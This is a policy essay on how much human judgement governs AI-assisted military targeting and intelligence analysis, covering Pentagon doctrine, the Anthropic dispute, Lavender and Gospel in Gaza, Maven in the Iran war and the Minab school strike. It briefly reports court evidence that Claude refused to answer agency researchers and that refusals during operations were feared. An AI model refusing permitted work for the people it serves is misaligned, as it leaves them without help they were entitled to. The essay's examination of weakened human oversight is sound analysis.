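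*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes to close the gap. Its definition of an autonomous weapon would include any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even software that directs munitions from elsewhere. CSIS wants this to cover every agent whose actions can lead to a kill. As worded, though, the definition would miss a program that only recommends targets, because an officer's approval is a further intervention. The program would fall outside this stricter category even if the officer approved its recommendations without scrutiny.

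In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. A week later Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. In late July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as pending. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The absence of a public version is weak evidence that none exists, since the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine that spring without telling anyone outside.

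### The new targeting doctrine and the assurances

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg disclosed the revision in June, in a report that NDTV carried. The doctrine describes current practice as having a human in the loop who "initiates actions". A new chapter on the future of targeting predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

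This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop. If the officer is busy, confused or out of contact, an attack that needs approval does not happen, but one that is only monitored goes ahead. The officer would still have a duty to call off an unlawful attack, but could fulfil it only by seeing what was about to happen in time to stop it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a September hearing in Washington doubted that people can keep up even now.

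The chapter forecasts such systems but does not order anyone to build them. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their areas. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

The Pentagon has been more categorical in public. "AI is not making lethal decisions", Hegseth told a Senate committee that spring. When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, an official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Another official told CNN that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop, a claim that Horowitz's account of the text contradicts.

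The assurances may well be accurate about most current operations, but they are not binding. "Critical" has no public definition, and the doctrine describes a different practice for future operations. All the assurances would still be true if an officer only glanced at a machine's recommendation before approving it.

Trump ordered the update to the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Their systems must be "controllable", which the memorandum defines as allowing people to monitor operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop would meet this requirement, and perhaps an analyst who reviewed results the next morning would too. The memorandum also holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but the sentence that does so covers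 free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, not attacks. EPIC, a US privacy group, dismissed even those commitments as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

The memorandum also rescinds its 2024 predecessor and associated guidance. A framework from that year contained one of the few American rules that required a human in the loop. It barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The new memorandum does not repeat this rule, though the rule may survive elsewhere, such as in the classified annex that the memorandum calls for.

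The limited evidence on how the Pentagon applies its existing guidelines is not reassuring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. Still, monitoring has to be planned if people on the loop are to replace people in the loop.

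### Anthropic and the right to set limits

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used it in the war with Iran. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the terms. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the central disagreement was that the Pentagon wanted provisions allowing "any lawful use", while Anthropic insisted on keeping restrictions against autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

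On 3 March Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two laws, and the company sued. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the action under one law was illegal because it punished Anthropic for criticizing the Pentagon's views on AI. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the risk depended on what Anthropic does, not why.

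Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two incidents in the evidence. At one agency, Claude would not answer questions from researchers. In the other incident, Anthropic said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during active operations, and the court found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

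On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Varona (2026) in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 18 November, the administration opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. For now, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it on Pentagon work, though other agencies may still buy it.

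Neither court decided how much human judgement an attack requires. The Pentagon and Anthropic both said publicly that humans should make lethal decisions, but they disagreed about who could make this a limit on use. If the Pentagon's assurance were a firm rule, Anthropic's condition on weapons would have added little restriction. But a condition in a contract would also have stayed in force if the doctrine changed, and such a change is expected, according to the April doctrine.

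The Pentagon still has a serious argument, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but a company answers to neither in the same way. An officer can't wait during an operation for a supplier to decide whether the mission is acceptable. CSIS, which takes no side in the lawsuit, also wants the government to own the software that directs autonomous forces, partly to insulate it from chief executives' decisions. The June memorandum makes a version of this view official policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or secretly alter a system that forces depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year.

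On the other hand, "any lawful use" is a broad permission when so little law addresses AI. That makes a supplier's refusal one of the few outside limits on what the armed forces may use a model for. It is a crude limit, since a company can refuse only for its own product and the Pentagon can turn to a rival. Congress could write a limit that applied to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing vendors.

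### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could do the same for many states at once. The CCW experts' September report calls for both human control and human judgement, which differ in substance. A commander exercises judgement by deciding to launch a missile that nobody can recall, whereas control, on most definitions, includes some power over the missile after launch. DiNapoli compares four definitions of meaningful human control. Three of them, from the group Article 36, the Red Cross committee and an association of robotics scholars, require an ability to intervene. The fourth, from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, does not.

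The United States has consistently preferred the term "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the talks, it repeatedly referred to "manual control", as if control meant operating the weapon by hand. In May 2024 it told the UN Secretary-General that the key issue is whether machines help to carry out the intention of commanders and operators. DiNapoli asks how a state could ensure that except through control. The American wording is closer to human authorship of purpose than a rule requiring approval would be, because an officer can approve an attack that carries out nobody's intention. But it does not specify whose intention counts, or how well that person must understand what the machine will do.

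States could impose a positive duty to keep weapons under human control, ban weapons that lack it (as Austria proposed in 2018), require procedures such as legal reviews, or combine these approaches. The November decision to develop an instrument left open whether that instrument would bind them.

The timing of human control also remains in dispute. The International Committee of the Red Cross has questioned whether control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects and attacks a target. The draft assurance that only humans can change mission parameters would not resolve this, because a state could comply by setting very broad parameters once and never changing them.

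### DiNapoli's case for a control standard

DiNapoli, a major in the US Army's legal corps, wants the Pentagon to stop describing human involvement in terms of loops and adopt meaningful human control as its standard for AI in targeting. DiNapoli objects that whether a person is in the loop or on it depends on how one defines the process. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The term also sets no minimum quality of involvement, so an inattentive operator is in the loop as much as an alert one.

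People who focus on the operator may also overlook the designers. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The navy first blamed the crew, who had become confused when steering control moved between stations. Safety investigators later found that the design of the touch-screen steering system had made such errors more likely.

DiNapoli proposes replacing the loop with a test, under which human control of a system is generally meaningful if a person keeps the ability "to understand and shape its outcomes". People can have this ability as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one of these roles requires more in another. He compares this to a father who, after years of teaching, trusts his own child to stop at the road but takes the neighbour's child by the hand. An analyst who asks an AI platform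 for ten priority targets shapes the list by writing the request, but her control is an illusion if the developers do not understand how the platform produces its answers.

Under this test, approval is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A soldier who presses the fire button whenever a light comes on fails the test. A gun that automatically shoots down incoming rockets can pass without anyone approving the shot, because engineers wrote and tested the rules that determine when it fires.

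If existing law already requires people to verify targets, weigh harm and take precautions, a further standard may seem to add nothing. DiNapoli answers that war needs a human on one side to recognise the humanity of the other, and that lawful attacks can still be wrong. He holds this view even though he expects that AI may sometimes judge proportionality and distinction better than people do.

DiNapoli imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following enemy fighters through a city. It waits until they leave a crowded street, then fires, killing the fighters and several civilians. If it had waited one more block, no civilians would have been nearby. He considers the strike lawful and suggests a human might have held fire.

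The example is weaker than it looks. Attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid civilian deaths, and the fighters were walking towards a known command post. If the attacker could have waited another minute without losing anything, a good lawyer would argue that the law already required it. The standard might not have saved the civilians either, because the drone's designers could have understood and shaped its behaviour through careful coding and testing, which DiNapoli accepts as a form of control. He could answer that control depends on context and that a crowded city calls for a person at the moment of attack. But then whether a person is required depends on a judgement about context, which the definition leaves open.

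The better argument for the standard is that it would also cover software that develops and nominates targets. By DiNapoli's own account, the Pentagon already meets the standard for weapons, though in a disjointed way, through testing, operators and oversight. It has much less policy on targeting software. A control standard would require someone to understand that software even when an officer approves each target at the end.

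### Where an approval is enough

An approval alone satisfies the promises that officials make in public and little of the law. The table covers the main rules and proposals.

| Rule or proposal | Is an approval enough? | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon assurances that humans decide | Yes | Make the final decision, however briefly |
| Anthropic's condition on the use of force | Yes, as Amodei described it | Make the final decision |
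| Distinction, proportionality and precautions | No | Verify the target, weigh the harm, minimise it and cancel if the facts change |
| Directive 3000.09 | No, and it does not require one for each target | Test and review the weapon; exercise judgement before using force |
| April 2026 doctrine on future systems | It foresees systems without one | Monitor what the AI starts |
| UN experts' 2026 report | Unclear | Exercise control and judgement, which states have not defined |
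| DiNapoli's test | No | Understand the system and be able to shape its outcomes |

None of these rules requires full authorship of purpose. Proportionality comes closest among the binding ones, because somebody must know what advantage the attack is meant to bring. An officer who approves the truck strike can leave the choice of war, campaign and district to others, but must know enough about the reason for the strike to recognise when it no longer holds. The law also expects the officer, or someone whose work the officer can reasonably rely on, to have checked the target. When software has done the checking, whether the officer could reasonably rely on it depends on what it did before the officer saw the screen.

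## What targeting software settles before a person approves

Between a sensor's first signal and an officer's approval, people and software collect data, detect objects, classify them, rank them, match them with weapons and present the result. Armed forces divide this work in different ways, and one program may do several parts of it, but each stage can use only what the previous one passed on. The officer can reject a target that was wrongly included, but will find it much harder to notice a fact that an earlier stage left out.

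### From sensor to screen

Before the officer in the truck example approves a strike, data collection has already settled which places the sensors cover and how old the other records are. The officer can ask for another drone pass if there is time, but the screen seldom shows where data is missing. An Israeli tool for monitoring evacuations in Gaza had this weakness. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a map of 620 blocks, coloured by how many residents had left, which helped officers decide what they could do in each block and with which weapons. The tool relied on location data from more than a million mobile phones. Because Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, a block full of people whose phones had died could look empty.

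At the detection stage, software marks shapes in the images that may be vehicles, launchers or people. The officer can dismiss a false alarm but never sees what the software missed. The software may miss a second army truck, which leaves the military with one fewer target, or a family sheltering beside the first truck, in which case the officer will leave them out when weighing the harm to civilians.

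Classification attaches a label, such as "army truck" or "farmer's truck". The officer can still look at the picture and disagree, and this check has been useful. In 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, the US military's Maven system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to describe the current version. The check also doesn't help when the label depends on something a picture can't show, such as whether a man belongs to an armed group.

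The software may rank the truck third or three-hundredth. If the officer has time to review only forty targets, the ranking in effect determines what happens to the rest. The officer may be free to change the order, but would need to know which criteria the software used and what is further down the list to do so sensibly.

Weapon-matching software, such as the Army's FIRESTORM, pairs the truck with a munition. The officer can ask for a smaller warhead or a delay. Any estimate of how many bystanders the strike would kill still depends on data from the collection stage, and the officer may have no second source for that data.

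How the software presents a target determines how much of this history the officer sees. In a March 2026 video, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer demonstrated how Maven moves a detection into a single "workflow" for commanders. Lyngaas reports that staff previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems. That was slow and surely produced its own mistakes, but people handled a target several times before a commander saw it. With one display, much of what the commander knows about a target depends on whether the designers included details such as the date of the imagery or a note from an analyst who disagreed.

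### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The most detailed accounts of such software in use come from Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas-led attacks of 7 October 2023. A system called Gospel lists structures to attack. According to press reports collected by Human Rights Watch, these include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military strikes to shock people into putting pressure on Hamas. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the Israeli military had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. The military said Gospel helped it find fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven at best.

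The other system, Lavender, selects people as targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system had selected someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the target was male. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

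If that rate held across the list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex could catch only the women among them. A wrongly marked man would pass that check however long the officer spent on it. To catch the error, someone would have had to examine the intelligence behind his score.

According to Human Rights Watch, analysts probably produce such a score by giving an algorithm data about people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. The algorithm would then look for traits that these people share and rate everyone else by how closely they match. A book by the then head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, describes a similar system. It suggests that being in a chat group with a suspected militant, or often changing phone or address, could raise a person's score, although people displaced by war also change address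 often. Fortune (2024) reports that the dataset included some civil defence workers and that the scores ran from one to 100. A score of this kind measures only resemblance to suspects, even though the law of armed conflict presumes that a person is a civilian.

Officers reportedly set the threshold above which a person became a target. This human decision probably mattered more than any single approval, since lowering the threshold by a few points could add thousands of names at once. An officer reviewing one name would have no way to see that the threshold had been lowered.

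Israel's military, the IDF, rejected much of this account in a reply to The Guardian. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and commanders to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

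This reply is partly compatible with what the officers said, because a directive can require an independent examination that people then carry out in 20 seconds. The denial about prediction is harder to accept. In February 2023 Unit 8200's head of AI presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology, though it could not document when and where the military used any of these systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. The 37,000 names, the 10% and the 20 seconds therefore rest on the testimony of unnamed people who were in a position to know.

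Before the war, several staff would discuss an individual target and a legal adviser would sign it off, according to the same testimony, which Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* relays from The Guardian's interviews. After the war began, the software replaced this process, and superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. One officer claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

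### A thousand targets a day

The United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 using the Maven Smart System, a planning platform from Palantir that runs partly on Anthropic's Claude. During the planning, Maven suggested targets, supplied their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). The AI tools also evaluated strikes afterwards. Humans still approved the targets. By long-standing practice, legal advisers review each nomination and a commander, usually of three-star rank, approves it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI could reduce hours or days of work to seconds and that humans would always decide what to shoot and when.

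US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. By 11 March, the twelfth day, they had hit 5,500, an average of about 460 a day. Israel had struck 3,400 by then. The American average is close to Israel's early in the Gaza war, when Israel attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, though the two militaries may count targets differently. General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said the system he built could handle over 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more.

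A large enough team of reviewers would have time to verify the targets for 1,000 strikes a day, although Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?* argues that human beings cannot verify that many. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 recommendations in a little under six hours. At 30 minutes each, the reviews would take 500 hours, which 42 people could manage in a day of twelve-hour shifts. A force able to carry out 1,000 strikes a day can surely find 42 reviewers. One person could get through the 37,000 names on Lavender's list in about five working weeks at 20 seconds a name, and a hundred analysts could have given each name half an hour in slightly less time. Where reviews last only seconds, somebody has chosen not to assign enough reviewers or not to wait for longer reviews.

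There are fewer commanders than reviewers. A single officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours, without sleeping, would have 86 seconds for each. The commander may reasonably rely on the reviewers, who can study fixed sites such as bases weeks before a war. But Cooper's assurance about final decisions leaves out how long the reviewers had, which is more informative than the commander's time per target. Even half an hour would be of little use to a reviewer whose only record of the target was wrong.

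### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, as parents were arriving to collect their children, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media put the toll at 175 or more according to the Washington Post, and at 168 children and 14 teachers according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156 in early April, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and seven parents. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The prosecutor's figure is probably the best of the Iranian ones, since it came later, lists the victims by category and is close to Bloomberg's.

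The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that a wall had separated it from the base since 2015 and it soon had its own entrances. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a legitimate military target, according to Just Security, and Central Command produced its coordinates from the agency's outdated information.

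At least two chances to correct the label had passed. An intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. The Pentagon's target-development platform also displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

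A preliminary US inquiry had concluded by March that American forces were responsible for the Iran school strike. The full investigation went to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, but the Pentagon had still not released it in mid-October. Advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The public knows of the findings only through officials, who told reporters that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and an over-reliance on AI all contributed. The order for an overwhelming opening assault had shortened the time for finalising targets, and the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff.

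Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike at Lamerd.

"Over-reliance on AI" has a fairly narrow meaning in these accounts. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the intelligence on the school. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements may be true, in which case staff had stopped checking for such problems because they believed the software did.

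Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude proposed the school, ranked it highly or misread an image of it. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site was probably on a target list already, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. People familiar with the strike disagreed about what the planners thought they were hitting. One said the building was listed as a factory, and another knew only of an arms depot in the area. Who approved the target is not public either.

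Software might even have prevented the strike. Targeting experts suggest, in a report summarised by The Decoder, that an automated comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to examine. After the strike, Palantir built tools to look for inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. These measures are sensible, but alerts about old intelligence already existed in the Minab case, so another alert would have helped only if someone had been obliged to act on it before the attack could proceed.

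### What is new when software does the filtering

In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that ranking, framing and narrowing constrain a person's judgement before the person engages with a decision. They distinguish five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
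| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options, predicts, shapes plans | Decides, with some reliance on the system | Bias and fewer options from an early stage |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks within set parameters | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring |
| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spread across many people |
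| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Sets strategy, away from the moment of action | Escalation and unclear attribution |

Maven and Lavender, as witnesses describe them, belong at level 2. The Pentagon's April targeting doctrine describes future AI that starts actions while people monitor it, which points to level 3. Annett and Giordano think that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply when autonomy increases, and the testimony from Gaza supports them. An officer who spends 20 seconds on a level 2 recommendation may scrutinise it less than an alert supervisor would at level 3. A system's level is therefore a poor guide to how much control anyone has over it. Annett and Giordano call the effects on people's thinking measurable but report no measurements, so experiments on reviewers are better evidence for this claim.

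They also point out that commanders may judge a strike's effects using the same data that led to it. Maven can both propose a target and help evaluate the strike, so an assessment that checked only whether the missiles hit the listed building would have recorded the Minab strike as a success.

Bode, in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, calls the resulting arrangement distributed agency. On this view, the ability to choose and act arises from how the officer and the machine work together, rather than belonging to the officer, who lends some of it to the machine. Several people and several linked systems usually take part, so a mapping of one officer and one screen would miss most of the interaction. Bode also criticises dividing work according to what people and machines each do best, because the division creates weaknesses that neither had alone. Minab is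 a good example, because staff assumed that spotting inconsistent data was the machine's kind of task, while the company that made the machine says it was not responsible for that task.

Bode suggests that giving machines a larger role may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. The strike on the school counts against this, since the fatal mistake was an old label in a database. But Bode also warns elsewhere in the brief that focusing on the final approval distracts people from how others prepared the data.

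However, distributed agency alone does not show that software has changed anything. Under the theory behind it, anything that takes part in a process has a share of agency, so even a card index had a share in any headquarters that used one. Staffs have always narrowed commanders' options, often using files that nobody had checked for years. An outdated record, an analyst's note in the wrong system and a hurried opening assault could have led to the school's destruction without any AI.

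A careless staff officer's mistakes affect only the targets that officer handles, whereas a bad training example or a threshold set too low in targeting software affects every name on the list. Staff officers may also disagree with each other, which gives a commander some warning, but a model's scores can all share the same error and still look consistent.

A score is also harder to question than a staff officer's judgment. A commander can ask the officer why a house is on the list and learn something from a hesitant answer. A language model can generate reasons on request, but they may not describe what produced the ranking. Many commanders probably never asked, but the older Israeli procedure at least put several people and a lawyer in a position to do so.

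The largest change may be in which policies a military can carry out. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says that Israel could not have marked tens of thousands of people for killing without AI. In earlier wars, the military had reserved such targeting for relatively senior figures. Once it had the list, it allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for one suspected junior militant, according to Abraham's sources, and usually struck people at home because that was where it could find them. In RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, Peter Layton argues that easily found targets came to crowd out more important ones, and that this may have helped push Israel towards a war of attrition.

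Layton's suggestion is hard to test. People set this policy, not the software. If Abraham's sources are right, they chose the threshold and the number of civilian deaths they would accept, and they decided to bomb homes. Commanders above the approving officers therefore had a good deal of authorship, and used it to authorise strikes that many people would consider crimes. The approving officers, who had 20 seconds for each name, had no part in those choices and almost no information to help them use a veto well.

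## Who decides what intelligence findings mean

The officers who worked through Lavender's list in Gaza at least decided whether each strike could go ahead. An analyst who signs off a paper for a president tells the reader that something is probably true and that her service has good reasons to think so, but her approval doesn't authorise any action.

In *AI and Expertise*, which the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* published in September 2026, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin explains why people rely on analysts. A policymaker can't sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner can't inspect an enemy's missiles, so they delegate both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. If the analyst then delegates the interpretation to a machine, the policymaker also depends on that machine and may not have been told.

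### How an assessment is made

Suppose a state has moved 40,000 troops to a neighbour's border, and the president's national security adviser asks whether it will invade within three months. If the adviser had asked whether the state could invade, an analyst would mostly need to count tanks and bridging equipment, but to say whether it will, she must also work out what its leader wants.

She gathers satellite images, intercepted calls, reports from human sources, diplomatic cables and local news, and decides how far to trust each. AI can sort and translate this material much faster than she can. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), which SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute wrote after workshops in Washington and Canberra, also expects AI to notice sudden spikes in reporting and to find the one report that contradicts the accepted view. Intelligence practitioners at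 the workshops cautioned that analysts become experts partly by reading things that turn out to be only loosely relevant, so software that filters those out could also remove one of the ways they learn.

Next she compares explanations. The troops may be there to invade, to frighten the neighbour into a concession, or for an exercise. Using analysis of competing hypotheses, she tests the evidence against all three at once to see which it fits best. In a key assumptions check, she lists what she has taken for granted, such as that the leader's generals tell him the truth. Both techniques take time, and analysts often skip them. A language model can propose ten explanations in a few seconds, and SCSP and ASPI think that at this stage its answers need to be plausible more than explainable. That is reasonable for brainstorming, but if she tests only the model's explanations, the model has done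 some of the inferring too.

She then states how sure she is. American analysts use fixed terms for likelihood, such as "unlikely" for a chance of 20 to 45% and "very unlikely" for 5 to 20%. They rate their confidence separately, based on how good the basis for the judgement is. She might call an invasion unlikely with only moderate confidence, because the judgement depends heavily on one human source.

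Colleagues in other teams and agencies then check that the paper reflects what they know, a step called coordination. Finally, supervisors, editors and sometimes executives test its logic and wording. The finished paper belongs to the organisation, or even to the whole intelligence community, not to the analyst who wrote it.

In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says no human was involved in writing it. Ellis expected AI "co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. He promised that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but it would help draft key judgements, which are a paper's main conclusions,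 and compare drafts with the agency's standards. It is hard to see how software could help draft those conclusions without doing some of the thinking.

### Approving a judgement

An officer who approves a strike for poor reasons has still made a decision, and could have stopped the missile by refusing. An intelligence judgement depends more closely on its reasons. "We judge with moderate confidence that an invasion is unlikely" implies that somebody weighed the evidence and became moderately confident. If the analyst has only read a machine's draft and found it sensible, no person has done that. The argument in the draft may not describe how the machine reached its conclusion, so the analyst may be vouching for reasoning that neither she nor the machine performed.

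Managers have always approved papers they did not write. A division chief who signs a paper on the troops may know much less about them than the analyst who wrote it. But the chief can ask her why she discounted an intercepted call, and she can answer from her own work. The chief's signature has value because it can be traced to the person who did the analysis. When the analyst too has only approved the paper, she can tell the chief how she checked it, but not why the argument runs as it does.

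Pfaff (2026), a professor at the US National Intelligence University, calls generative AI a "co-author of analytic reasoning" in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, published in *Studies in Intelligence*. The phrase resembles "moral co-authorship", but Pfaff uses it to describe a problem. AI affects how analysts frame a question and which options they consider, well before they reach a conclusion. Under time pressure, an analyst may go from interpreting the evidence to being an "arbiter of synthetic cognition".

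Pfaff also asserts that AI cannot think, partly on the ground that a language model will output this claim if asked. This is poor evidence, since the article warns analysts against treating a model's output as authoritative. The worry about approval doesn't depend on whether AI can think, because an analyst who signed a machine's draft would be unable to explain the judgement as her own even if the machine had reasoned superbly.

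### What a reviewer can check

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, sets the rules for American intelligence analysis. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued a version in 2015 that requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Analysis must also meet nine tradecraft standards, which are rules for how analysts do their work. ODNI revised the directive in June 2023, and its public page, *IC Analytic Standards*, lists the same nine.

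A reviewer with only the finished paper can check some of what these standards require, but the rest depends on what the person who reached the judgement did.

| Tradecraft standard | What a reviewer can check in the text | What depends on the person who reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the sources | Whether the descriptions are present and match the files | Having weighed the sources before settling on a conclusion |
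| Explain uncertainty | Whether the paper uses the fixed terms and gives causes of doubt | Holding the stated level of confidence |
| Separate evidence from assumptions and judgements | Whether the paper keeps them apart | Noticing which assumptions the conclusion needs |
| Analyse alternatives | Whether plausible alternatives appear | Having been willing to adopt one of them |
| Be relevant, argue clearly, use visuals well | Nearly everything | Knowing what the reader needs |
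| Explain changes from earlier judgements | Whether the paper mentions them | Knowing what caused the change |
| Be accurate | Little until events unfold | Making the best judgement the evidence allows |

Some of the directive's wording makes little sense without such a person. The objectivity standard requires analysts to work "with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning". An approver can be aware of a draft's assumptions, but those assumptions are not the approver's own. Under the accuracy standard, the reader should receive the message the analyst intended to send, so an analyst must have intended one.

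Independence from politics is harder for a reviewer to check. A reviewer can spot a sentence that argues for a policy but can't tell from the text whether an analyst lowered a probability from 50% to 40% because her superiors wanted to avoid alarm. A model has no career to protect, which may be an advantage. But it could still have absorbed a slant from its training data or the wording of a request, and an approver would find that slant no easier to detect than a colleague's timidity.

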